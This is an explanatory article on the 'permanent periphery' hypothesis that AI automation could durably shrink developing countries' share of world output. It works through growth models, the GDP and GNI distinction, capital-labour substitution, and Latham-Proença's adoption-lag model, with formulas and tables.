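# The "permanent periphery" hypothesis: AI automation and developing countries' share of world GDP

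## What does the hypothesis claim, and how is a country's share measured?

The permanent periphery hypothesis claims that AI automation will lower developing countries' share of world output, and that the loss will last. Developing countries are the low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification, a group that still includes China. Because China also builds some of the most advanced AI, writers on the subject usually class it with the United States and ask about the other developing countries.

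The phrase "permanent periphery" comes from Anton Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, took a fear common in San Francisco, that AI would lock people into a "permanent underclass", and applied it to countries. He did so because the US government can tax or restrain the AI companies, while the governments of the 193 countries without a frontier developer cannot. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht said that by default such countries take on the risks of AI and get little of the benefit.

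Leicht writes mainly about "middle powers", countries such as Japan or Italy with advanced economies and no frontier AI. Leicht does not expect them to become poor, but to keep growing at about the pace the world has known since the Industrial Revolution while their exports buy an "ever-shrinking slice" of a world economy that grows much faster. Leicht discusses low- and middle-income countries in one short passage, conceding that their task is harder in many ways but adding that they have fewer strategic assets to misuse. The stakes are different for these countries, because an Italian household that falls behind the frontier still lives well by today's standards, while a household in Malawi does not.

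### Three separate claims

Discussions of AI and development often conflate three predictions: that developing countries' share of world GDP falls, that catch-up growth stops, and that incomes fall in absolute terms. Catch-up growth means income per person rises faster in poorer countries than in richer ones, so the gap narrows. In Leicht's account, middle powers lose share without losing income, which can happen because a country's share falls whenever its GDP grows more slowly than world GDP.

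*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) counts 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, with an average income of $4,200. Their combined income is therefore $22.7 trillion a year. World GDP in 2025 was $118.4 trillion, according to the World Bank series *Gross Domestic Product for World*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED, so these countries produce about 19% of the total.

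If developing countries' output grows by 4% a year for 20 years and output everywhere else grows by 9%, their share of world output falls from 20% to about 8%. With continuous compounding, their output multiplies by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, and the rest of the world's by exp(1.8), or about 6. The world economy has never grown that fast, but models of heavy automation produce such rates. If developing countries' population grows by 1% a year, their income per person still rises by about 80%.

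The general rule is easiest to state with a ratio. If s is the developing countries' share, then s/(1 − s) is their output divided by everyone else's, and over T years

s/(1 − s) at the end = s/(1 − s) at the start × exp(−growth gap × T),

where the growth gap is the rest of the world's growth rate minus the developing countries' own. In the example the ratio starts at 0.25, the gap is 0.05 and T is 20. The ratio therefore shrinks by the factor exp(−1) to 0.092, which corresponds to a share of 8.4%. Only the gap enters the formula. The same loss of share can go with rising, flat or shrinking output:

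| Developing countries' growth | Growth elsewhere | Share after 20 years (from 20%) | Developing countries' output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 8.4% | 2.2 times today's |
| 0% | 5% | 8.4% | unchanged |
| −2% | 3% | 8.4% | 0.67 times today's |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.2 times today's |

A forecast that developing countries' share will fall therefore does not imply that they will become poorer. Anyone who predicts absolute losses also has to explain why output or incomes in those countries would shrink.

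A country's share of world output and its catch-up can also diverge, because the share depends on total output and catch-up depends on output per person. If the population of developing countries grows one percentage point a year faster than the population elsewhere, their income per person can grow up to one point a year more slowly than the rest of the world's without their share falling. Sub-Saharan Africa is close to this case. Its output grew by 4.1% in 2025, compared with 1.8% in advanced economies, according to the World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026), a summary of its June outlook. Yet over 2016–24, GDP per person fell by about 0.3% a year in the region and rose by 1.9% a year in the United States, according to *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), which draws on World Bank data.

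### GDP or GNI, and at which exchange rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that producers inside a country add in a year, whoever owns them. Gross national income (GNI) is what the country's residents earn, including their income from abroad but excluding what foreigners earn inside the country. If an American company runs a data centre in Kenya, all the value the centre adds counts toward Kenya's GDP, but the profits count toward American GNI. Dividends that a Brazilian pension fund collects from a foreign chipmaker add to Brazil's GNI but not its GDP.

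So far, the choice between GDP and GNI makes little difference for developing countries as a group. Their GDP in 2024, including China's, was $39.4 trillion, or 35% of the world total (FRED, *Gross Domestic Product for Low and Middle Income Countries*), and their GNI was $38.7 trillion (FRED, *Gross National Income for Low and Middle Income Countries*). Some of the gap may come from data revisions, since the GDP series is more recent. The gap could grow much larger if the owners of models, chips and data centres come to collect a large part of world income and few of them live in developing countries. GNI would then be the better guide to what people there can afford.

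The World Bank also uses GNI per person to sort countries into income groups. On the current thresholds, which Our World in Data lists, a country is low-income up to $1,175 a year and high-income above $14,375. A country that becomes rich leaves the developing group and takes its output with it, which distorts comparisons of the group's share over time. The July 2026 update moved six countries up a class but none into the high-income class, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). China is not far below the high-income threshold, and when it crosses, the "developing" share of world GDP will drop from over a third to about a fifth, even if no country's output falls. Statistical revisions can also move countries between groups. Jordan moved up after its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo moved up after a census cut its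 estimated population by 11.7%. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore has to follow a fixed list of countries, with China counted separately.

The choice of exchange rate matters more. Market rates are those at which currencies trade. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates are set so that a given sum buys the same amount in each country. Because haircuts, rent and bus fares are cheap in poor countries, those countries' output looks larger at PPP than at market rates. At PPP, China's economy overtook that of the United States in the mid-2010s and reached about $35 trillion by 2024, according to Our World in Data. At market rates it is still well behind. Statistics Times (2024), which compiles International Monetary Fund figures, put projected world GDP for 2024 at $110 trillion at market rates and $195 trillion at PPP.

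The World Bank's growth figures allow a rough estimate of how much the choice between market exchange rates and PPP changes developing countries' share. World growth in 2025 was 2.9% with market-rate weights and 3.5% with PPP weights, because PPP gives more weight to developing economies, which grow faster. If advanced economies grew by 1.8% and developing ones by 4.4%, the averages imply a developing-country weight of about 42% at market rates and 65% at PPP. The estimate is crude because it treats growth within each group as the same under both weightings, and because the Bank's category of "emerging market and developing economies" includes some high-income countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Poland. Still, the difference between the two weights is larger than most changes anyone could hope to detect within a few years.

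PPP suits questions about how people live, while market rates suit questions about what a country can buy from abroad, since chips, robots and access to AI models all trade at international prices. But market rates are distorted by currency swings. The dollar GDP of low- and middle-income countries fell by 3% in 2015, when the dollar was strong and commodities were cheap, even though these countries produced more goods and services. Applying the World Bank's growth rates for 2023 and 2024 to the share formula raises the group's share of world GDP from 35.9% in 2022 to about 37% in 2024, but in current dollars its share fell to 35.3%. Inflation and exchange rates account for most of the difference, so studies using different series could report opposite trends for the same two years.

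### Divergence, convergence and the stall since 2019

According to Coefficient Giving, GDP per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Any figure for Malian income in 1800 is a rough reconstruction, but the order of magnitude is still useful. British income per person needed to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali's to widen the gap fivefold over some 225 years. British income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1800, so the same ratios imply that Mali's has at least doubled, even as it fell far behind. With the five-point growth gap in the worked example, the same widening would take 32 years.

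Historians call the split between the industrialising countries and the rest the Great Divergence. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), warns that AI could cause another. The report understates earlier inequality when it describes a world in 1800 with "almost no income gap" between regions, a claim the Malian figure contradicts. In *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, the economic historian Stephen Broadberry dates the split between Europe and Asia to the eighteenth century. Price research summarised at VoxEU finds that, from the 1500s on, northwest Europe was further ahead of the major Asian countries than Angus Maddison's standard estimates suggested. This slightly weakens the parallel with AI, because industrial technology widened gaps that already existed, and whatever opened them may also explain part of what followed.

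The long divergence eventually reversed as catch-up growth strengthened from the late 1980s, and there has been absolute convergence since 2000, according to *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Absolute convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average than richer ones, without adjusting for differences in schooling, institutions or policy. In current dollars, the GDP of low- and middle-income countries rose about sevenfold between 2000 and 2024, from $5.7 trillion to $39.4 trillion. World GDP a little more than tripled, so these countries' share roughly doubled. China supplied the largest part of that gain, but the change extended to other countries, and the share of economies classed as low-income has fallen from 30% in 1987 to 11% now.

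Since then the group's share of world GDP has largely stopped moving, staying between 35% and 36% from 2021 to 2024. In its June forecast, the World Bank (2026) expects that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their gap in income per person with advanced economies. Fortune (2026), citing the same forecast, reported that almost half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019. In January the World Bank (2026) found that one in four developing economies was poorer than in 2019. According to the Bank's January projections, reported by BusinessDay, income per person across developing economies is only about 12% of the advanced-economy level.

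The World Bank attributes the slowdown to a series of shocks since 2019, most recently the energy crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Its June outlook presents AI mainly as something that might raise growth. Because stalled catch-up and absolute losses already have other causes in many countries, evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that AI adds to them. The stall is also not universal. Viet Nam's GNI grew by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025, enough to lift the country into the upper-middle-income class. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes development progress as the weakest in 75 years but AI as a rare path to greater prosperity.

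### Capital and labour

Whether AI would restart catch-up or end it depends largely on how machines and people combine in production. In economics, labour is people's work, and capital is the machines, buildings and software used in production. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A lorry and its driver are complements, since a second lorry is worth little without someone to drive it, and a driver with a lorry can earn more than a porter with a handcart. A self-driving lorry is a substitute for the driver.

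Machines can be both substitutes for workers and complements to them in the same economy. In Latham-Proença's model, production requires many tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Within each task, people and machines are substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, because more welding can't make up for a lack of truck driving. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, extra machines make those people's work more valuable, so investors have a reason to put machines in a country that has many workers and few machines. For example, firms bring equipment to export factories in Viet Nam, where the people to run it cost less than in Japan or the United States.

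## Why would full automation stop poorer countries from catching up?

Investors put equipment in Viet Nam because machines are scarce there, and this scarcity is also the textbook reason poor countries can grow faster than rich ones. Full automation would remove the incentive, because an investor whose machines run without workers gains nothing from putting them where workers are plentiful.

### Why capital earns more where it is scarce

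Economists usually set out the textbook account with the Cobb–Douglas production function,

Y = K^a (AL)^(1 − a).

Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. A is their productivity, which depends on techniques, skills and institutions. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in rich countries.

The return on capital is the extra output from one more unit of it. Here it equals a × (K/AL)^(a − 1), which falls as capital per worker rises because each new machine has fewer workers available to run it. Suppose two countries have equally productive workers, but the poorer one has a tenth as much capital per worker. With a = 1/3, its return on capital is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as high. If $100 of new equipment adds $10 a year to output in the rich country, it adds $46 in the poor one.

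Suppose both countries save 21% of their output, 5% of capital wears out each year, workers' productivity rises by 2% a year and population is constant. If the rich country has settled into steady growth of 2%, the poor one starts out growing at about 10.5%. Its growth slows as it accumulates capital, and eventually the two countries have the same income per person.

Catch-up is harder in practice because workers in different countries are not equally productive. The poor country in the example already earns 46% of the rich country's income per person with a tenth of the capital. Britain's income per person is 25 times Mali's, and if capital were the only difference between them, Mali would need to have less than a fifteen-thousandth of Britain's capital per worker. Most of the income gap must therefore come from differences in productivity, A. A country with a tenth of the capital and a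 tenth of the productivity offers investors no higher return, which is one reason why capital sometimes flows out of poor countries. Catch-up needs both better techniques and more capital, and each helps the other, since workers who learn a better technique can use more machines.

### When machines need no workers

If machines can do all the work, output depends on capital alone:

Y = AK.

A is now the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. If that output is machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, so the return on capital is A in every country that uses the same technology, no matter how much capital it has. A country that saves a fraction s of its output grows at the rate sA − δ, where δ is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

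The Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel make this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), crediting its central point to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Once capital can readily replace labour, they argue, poor countries can no longer grow quickly by drawing on their underused labour. To a first approximation, countries' relative incomes per person then stay proportional to the capital per person they started with.

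In the two-country example, the income gap would widen from today's ratio of about two to one as machines came to produce far more than people do. It would then freeze at ten to one, the ratio of the capital stocks. This could happen without the poor country losing any income.

Differences in saving then matter far more than they do now. Suppose A is 0.5, depreciation is 10%, and the rich country saves 40% of its output while the poor country saves 30%. The rich country grows by 10% a year and the poor one by 5%. An income gap of ten to one becomes 27 to one after 20 years and about 120 to one after 50, even though the poor country's own income rises twelvefold over those 50 years. The gap keeps widening indefinitely. Under Cobb–Douglas with a = 1/3, the same difference in saving would leave the rich country only about 15% richer in the long run.

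By the same formula, if the poor country saved 40% and the rich one 30%, the tenfold gap would close in 46 years. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to pull ahead because they tend to save more and have access to better investments, but their evidence concerns rich and poor households and does not carry over directly to countries. China, for example, has long saved a much larger share of its income than the United States.

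Copying better techniques would still help a poor country. Suppose it runs its machines badly, so that its A is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and that both countries save 30%. It then grows by 2% a year while the rich country grows by 5%. Adopting the rich country's methods raises its output by a quarter at once and its growth rate to 5%, which stops the gap from widening. The one-off gain could be much larger than a quarter, because much of today's gap lies in productivity. But once the poor country has the same technology as the rich one, copying can't raise its growth rate any further.

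### How replaceable labour has to be

The catch-up mechanism fades if capital and labour become gross substitutes, which can happen before machines match people at everything. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity of substitution between them exceeds one. This elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Below one, the two are gross complements, and at exactly one, production is Cobb–Douglas.

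A more general formula covers all these cases:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A and B measure the productivity of capital and labour and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If capital and labour are complements (ρ below zero) and the workforce is fixed, output can never exceed BL, however many machines the country builds. If they are substitutes (ρ above zero), output has no ceiling and the return on capital never falls below A. Capital can then drive growth on its own, provided that sA exceeds depreciation, and labour's share of income approaches zero as capital accumulates.

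In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell uses the example Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))², which has an elasticity of substitution of two. If A, B and L all equal one, and the rich country has one unit of capital while the poor country has a tenth of a unit, the return on capital is 2.1 times as high in the poor country. If both countries then have a thousand times as much capital, the ratio falls to 1.07. The poor country's advantage in returns shrinks as capital becomes plentiful everywhere, even though labor and capital still complement each other a little.

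Trammell and Patel accept the standard view that capital and labour have been complements until now. They wrote partly in answer to Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* treats the two as already being substitutes. In rich countries, the owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of income, with no lasting rise as the number of machines grew. Studies of firms and industries find that the return on capital drops quickly as its supply increases. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports low substitutability in the United States. Growth at the frontier has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently if capital could easily replace labour.

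This is strong evidence about the past in rich economies, but much less of it comes from poor ones, and none of it can show when the relationship will change. One sign of that change would be a product with no human pay anywhere in its supply chain. In a conversation Patel published in June 2026, Trammell said no such product exists yet. Even for American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value added along the whole supply chain, and workers receive the rest.

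### Natural resources and the location of factories

Minerals, energy and land could still earn money for a country whose workers no longer attract investment. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel argue that even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field, their share of world income would probably take a long time to exceed 5%. By comparison, developing countries other than China now produce about 19% of world output. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

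Resources' 5% share of income could rise. Trammell and Patel expect resources eventually to take nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, which could favor the many poor countries with a lot of sunny land for each dollar of capital. That outcome looks distant. Humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised for publication in 2026). Until then, having more land per dollar of capital gives poor countries only a slight advantage. If resources take 5% of income and capital the other 95%, a country with a tenth of the capital and the same resources per person offers a return on capital about 12% higher, compared with 364% higher in the Cobb–Douglas example.

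Today a shortage of skilled workers keeps many investors out of poor countries. Trammell and Patel point out that without this bottleneck, robot factories could be built anywhere, including places with few people or little schooling. If returns are nearly equal everywhere, small differences in energy costs, taxes or political risk could draw a large part of world production to developing countries.

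The prediction that relative incomes will freeze is therefore about GNI. Developing countries' share of world GDP could stay constant or rise while their share of world GNI fell. Suppose a foreign company builds an automated factory in Malawi that adds $500 million a year to GDP, employs nobody and buys nothing locally. Ignoring depreciation, a 10% tax on the profits would raise Malawi's GNI by only $50 million, and a higher rate might lead the company to build elsewhere.

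The forecast also assumes that owners keep their property. In *Dos Capital*, a round-up of responses to the essay, thezvi lists unlimited protection of private property among the essay's unstated assumptions. A government that hosts a lot of foreign capital has a motive to weaken that protection, although investors who feared seizure would be slow to build there.

### Work that stays human

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that activities whose productivity grows slowly, such as live entertainment, take up a larger share of people's spending as everything else becomes cheaper. If AI can do most tasks but not all, this Baumol effect could make human labour more valuable than it is now, and poor countries have most of the world's labour.

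Trammell and Korinek use a model of complementary tasks like Latham-Proença's. When machines take over half of the tasks that still need people, each worker can concentrate on the other half. If machines are abundant and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, going from 50% to 75% automation quadruples output per worker. Wages rise in proportion, and a new machine is still most valuable where workers lack one. In this model, the reason for catch-up remains even at 99% automation, although people in poor countries would have to be able to do the remaining tasks.

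*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but can fall before automation is complete if machines take over tasks faster than capital accumulates.

People might also choose to keep some work human. In the June conversation, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which buyers valued a one-off art print much more when a person had made it than when an AI had. Imas expects the same preference to matter in ordinary jobs, for example when a doctor delivers a machine's diagnosis.

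In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Trammell shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share of income high if people tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful. Trammell argues that it probably won't, because inventors keep adding new goods. For example, an observer in Mongolia around the year 1000 might have expected people eventually to have enough horses, cheese and yurts and to spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people bought cars and phones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP.

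Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) uses a thought experiment to present an extreme version of the opposite case. If machines became as abundant as air, nobody would pay to use them, and their owners would earn nothing. A country's initial stock of capital would then hardly matter. Trammell's point about new goods is a reason to doubt that machines will run out of valuable uses, but it rests on historical analogy and can't show what people will want once machines can make almost anything.

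Even if people keep paying for human work, poor countries may receive little of the money. The customers with the most to spend will live mainly where the capital is owned, and much of the work people want humans to do takes place in person. A Malawian nurse can't sit with a patient in California without moving there. Tourism and remote services would spread some of the income, but labour's share of income could still be high worldwide and low in Malawi.

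Catch-up could also stop even if labour were still needed. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without human labour, but making consumption goods still requires people and follows the Cobb–Douglas formula. Labour's share of consumption then stays constant. If two such countries save at the same rate and neither invests in the other, their capital stocks grow at the same pace, so a tenfold gap in capital never closes. With a = 1/3, consumption per person in the poor country stays at 46% of the rich country's level, compared with 10% under Y = AK.

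### If automation stops short of the limit

Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that Trammell and Patel move too quickly from easy substitution to an economy where labour's share is zero. He describes an intermediate case in which capital's share of income rises to 50%, 60% or 70% and then levels off. Capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% however many machines there are.

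The test is even harder to pass if the saving rate is fixed. In the earlier example, A was 0.5 and the poor country saved 30% of its output. If depreciation rises from 10% to 30%, the country's capital goes from growing 5% a year to shrinking 15% a year. Its capital would then grow only if its machines produced more than their own value every year.

Labour can keep its value even if machines are perfect substitutes for it, so Albrecht overstates another part of the case by claiming that it becomes worthless. In the simplest such formula, Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, an extra worker still adds B to output. Labour's share of income falls towards zero only because capital grows faster than labour.

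Albrecht writes about income shares and taxes, not countries, but one can extend the argument to catch-up by raising the parameter a in the Cobb–Douglas formula. The table again compares two countries with equally productive workers, one with a tenth of the other's capital per worker. The last column assumes equal saving rates, constant populations, 5% depreciation and productivity growth of 2% a year, and is most accurate once the gap is small.

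| Capital's share of income (a) | Return on capital, poor country relative to rich | Income per person, poor country relative to rich | Years to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4.6 times | 46% | 15 |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 32% | 20 |
| 70% | 2.0 times | 20% | 33 |
| 95% | 1.1 times | 11% | about 200 |
| 100% | the same | 10% | never |

At a capital share of 70%, catch-up doesn't stop, but it takes about twice as long as it does today and has further to go. Rapid obsolescence would speed it up, because a head start in machines is worth less when the machines soon have to be replaced. With 30% depreciation, the time to close half the gap in the 70% row falls from 33 years to about seven. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good one against the claim that catch-up will end, but a weaker one against the claim that it will slow. Trammell and Patel predict only that it "will slow or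 end".

Albrecht has since described the critique as a response to "one tiny part" of the essay, in a comment that thezvi quotes. Trammell's follow-up for Forethought does not mention Albrecht and deals with the demand for human work, not obsolescence. The original essay acknowledges that graphics chips lose about 30% of their value a year. It also predicts interest rates many times higher than 5% under full automation, so it evidently assumes that returns will clear Albrecht's hurdle, but it does not show that they would at every level of accumulation.

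### Growth in an automated economy

In their revised review, Trammell and Korinek find that if capital becomes a gross substitute for labour throughout production, then under almost any standard assumptions, growth in the economies that automate accelerates sharply and labour's share of income falls toward zero. With fixed technology, output grows exponentially as machines build more machines. If the machines also improve steadily, the growth rate keeps rising.

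Scarce resources weaken this result but don't overturn it. If resources receive 5% of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times in an economy where capital receives a third of income. Technical progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

These results are conditional and come from models of a single economy, with no division into rich and poor countries. Trammell and Korinek give no probability that the conditions will hold, and they find no sign in economic data so far that capital and labour have become substitutes. For the periphery, the models imply that the acceleration starts from whatever capital a country already has, so a country that begins with little capital has little to multiply.

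If only research were automated, technology might advance faster, but production would still need people, and an imported machine would still be most valuable where workers lacked one. Using one estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automated research would raise long-run growth from a third to half of the population growth rate. They add that it could also speed up the automation of everything else.

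Full automation need not arrive everywhere at once, even if every country can buy the same robots. In one of the review's models, firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that replace them. Robots are profitable only where wages are high enough. With a = 1/3, this happens once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that can do one worker's job. When a rich country reaches that point, workers in a country with a tenth of its capital per worker still cost less than robots, and equipment for them earns 4.6 times the rich country's return. Capital accumulation can therefore keep narrowing the gap until the poor country's wages are high enough to make robots profitable. But if robots became ten times cheaper in the meantime, the poor country would reach that point without accumulating any more capital.

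## How much does it matter if poorer countries automate later?

As machines get cheaper, they become worth buying in low-wage countries, but later than in rich ones. Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has modelled how much this delay could hurt developing countries other than China, which he counts as a frontier economy. He assumes that AI speeds up growth in the frontier economies and that the other developing countries get the same boost some years later. Under these assumptions alone, the income gap widens even if no country becomes poorer.

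### How long is the delay?

In the model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. The machine's cost depends on how hard the task is, how far machine prices have fallen worldwide, and local conditions such as interest rates and power cuts. The cost of labour is the wage divided by the amount of work the person does. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also process fewer accounts a year, so the cost per account differs by much less than thirtyfold.

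Latham-Proença assumes that machine costs halve every h years and that firms automate the easiest tasks first. If most tasks are of middling difficulty, the share that machines perform follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

In a poorer country, machine costs have to fall further before each task is worth automating. Let R be the country's cost disadvantage, meaning the cost of machines relative to labour there, divided by the same ratio at the frontier. Costs must then fall by an extra factor of R, and the number of halvings this takes is the base-2 logarithm of R. The adoption lag, D, is therefore

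D = h × log2(R).

With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, closing the gap takes 3.32 halvings, so the lag D is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years. Every task is automated later by the same number of years, so the poorer country's S-curve has the same shape as the frontier's but starts D years later.

In the Coefficient Giving post that introduces the model, Latham-Proença gives four reasons for the lag. One is that much of American GDP comes from cognitive work such as banking, law and software, which AI will probably automate first, while farming and mining matter more in Mali. Another is that robots and self-driving lorries are expensive, and borrowers in poor countries pay higher interest rates. An AI boom could raise those rates further by drawing capital towards the frontier.

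Low wages also delay automation. In Latham-Proença's example, an employer pays $50,000 a year for a robot that does one person's job. The robot is $15,000 a year cheaper than a worker in Seattle, who costs $65,000, but $48,000 more expensive than a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Finally, many poor countries lack reliable electricity, skilled managers and existing equipment. A Chinese carmaker can add a smarter robot to a line that already has robots, but Zambia has no car factories.

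The lag formula captures the last three reasons but not the type of output, which would require a different mix of tasks for each country. In the robot example, the robot becomes profitable in Seattle when its annual cost falls to $65,000, and in Lilongwe when it falls to $2,000. If the cost halves every three years, Lilongwe reaches that point 15 years after Seattle. If the Lilongwe worker gets a third as much done as the Seattle worker, the robot becomes profitable in Lilongwe at $6,000, and the lag is about ten years.

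Faster technical progress shortens the lag. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the frontier's transition and the poorer country's delay would both be half as long. The gap would open sooner but end up smaller.

### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

Latham-Proença compares two versions of the same developing country, one that gets the AI boost immediately and one that gets it D years later. While the boost is still increasing, the country without the lag is always further along and growing faster. At any moment, the logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes equals the boost to growth added up over the last D years. Once both countries have the full boost, B, this sum is B × D. The gap then stops widening, and

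income without the lag / income with the lag = exp(BD).

In the central scenario, growth in frontier economies rises from 2% to 18% a year, so B is 16 percentage points. With a ten-year lag, the ratio is exp(1.6), or 4.95. Latham-Proença compares this to a cycling race, in which a 30-second lead becomes a longer distance when the riders speed up on a descent.

In the central scenario, the frontier takes 15 years to automate, with a few years for software and research and roughly another decade for factories, power supplies, logistics and regulation. The income ratio is about 2.7 when the frontier finishes and 4.95 ten years later, when the delayed country finishes too. By comparison, the gap between Britain and Mali took about two centuries to widen fivefold.

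Automation may not spread along an S-curve. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow the standard S-curve once one measures how intensively adopters use them. But as long as the poorer country follows the same curve as the frontier, the final ratio depends only on B and D, so a different curve would change when the gap opens but not its final size.

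Under the model's central settings, average income in developing countries rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years even with the lag, which is above today's threshold for a high-income country. Without the lag, it would reach about $108,000. The model can't show whether AI would make anyone poorer, because it contains no way for one country's automation to reduce another's income.

### The effect on developing countries' share

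The ratio of 4.95 compares a developing country with itself, so finding the group's share of world output takes another step. Latham-Proença sets ordinary growth in income per person at 2.5% a year in developing countries and 2% at the frontier. Over 25 years, this half-point advantage offsets a little of the loss. If the group starts with a fifth of world output, everyone else belongs to the frontier and populations are constant, its output relative to everyone else's becomes

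0.25 × exp(−1.6 + 0.125) = 0.057.

That is a share of 5.4%. If the group's population grew one percentage point a year faster than elsewhere, the share would be nearly 7%.

The loss is smaller if automation stops short. Latham-Proença calculates the frontier's final growth rate, g, from the fraction m of today's human tasks that machines take over:

g + 5% = (7%)^(1 − m) × (23%)^m.

Subtracting the 5% depreciation from 7% and 23% gives growth of 2% and 18%. Growth reaches 12.1% if machines take over 75% of the remaining tasks and 7.7% if they take over half, so automating half of them produces only about a third of the full boost. This pattern comes from an approximation that Latham-Proença chose for simplicity, not from the task model.

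| Scenario | Frontier growth at the end | Income without the lag, relative to income with it | Developing countries' share after 25 years (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, no lag | 18% | 1 | 22% |
| Full automation, 5-year lag | 18% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Full automation, 10-year lag | 18% | 4.95 | 5% |
| 75% of remaining tasks, 10-year lag | 12.1% | 2.7 | 9% |
| 50% of remaining tasks, 10-year lag | 7.7% | 1.8 | 14% |

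These shares are probably too low, because some countries outside the developing group, such as Italy and Japan, may also automate late. If half of the output outside the group also gets the boost ten years late, the group's share in the central scenario ends near 9% instead of 5%.

However, Latham-Proença thinks lags of 15 or 20 years are a real possibility. With a 20-year lag and full automation, the income ratio would keep rising for 35 years and reach about 25.

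### Where the 18% comes from

Korinek and Suh simulated economies in which machines take over every task within 20 years or within five. Both economies settle into growth of 18% a year, because under full automation the long-run rate is

g = (A − ρ − δ)/η.

A is the annual output of a unit of capital, δ is depreciation, ρ measures how impatient households are, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rapid growth. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5, δ at 0.10, ρ at 0.04 and η at 2, so growth is (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2, or 18% a year.

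To grow 18% a year, households in the model have to invest 56% of output, which they do because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. If they invested only 25%, the economy would grow 2.5% a year with the same machines, and a ten-year lag would hardly matter. Latham-Proença points out that 18% growth is possible with an investment rate of 25% if a unit of capital produces 0.92 units of output a year and only 5% of the capital wears out annually. He has no credible estimate of how productive a fully automated stock of robots, mines and power stations would be, and describes the 18% as a benchmark from another model.

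Scarce resources could also limit growth. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10% of income. If technology doesn't otherwise improve, growth eventually stops, because each additional machine has less of the resource to work with. Automated research could instead keep growth accelerating beyond 18%.

Latham-Proença uses 5% depreciation to calculate growth under partial automation, but the 18% figure assumes 10%. This inconsistency in the calibration doesn't matter much. Using 10% throughout would raise final growth from 12.1% to 12.7% in the 75% case and from 7.7% to 8.3% in the 50% case.

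### What earlier technologies suggest about the lag

The main evidence for the ten-year lag comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 technologies, from cotton spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology in each country, Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve to the growth in its use, allowing for the country's income. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less intensively.

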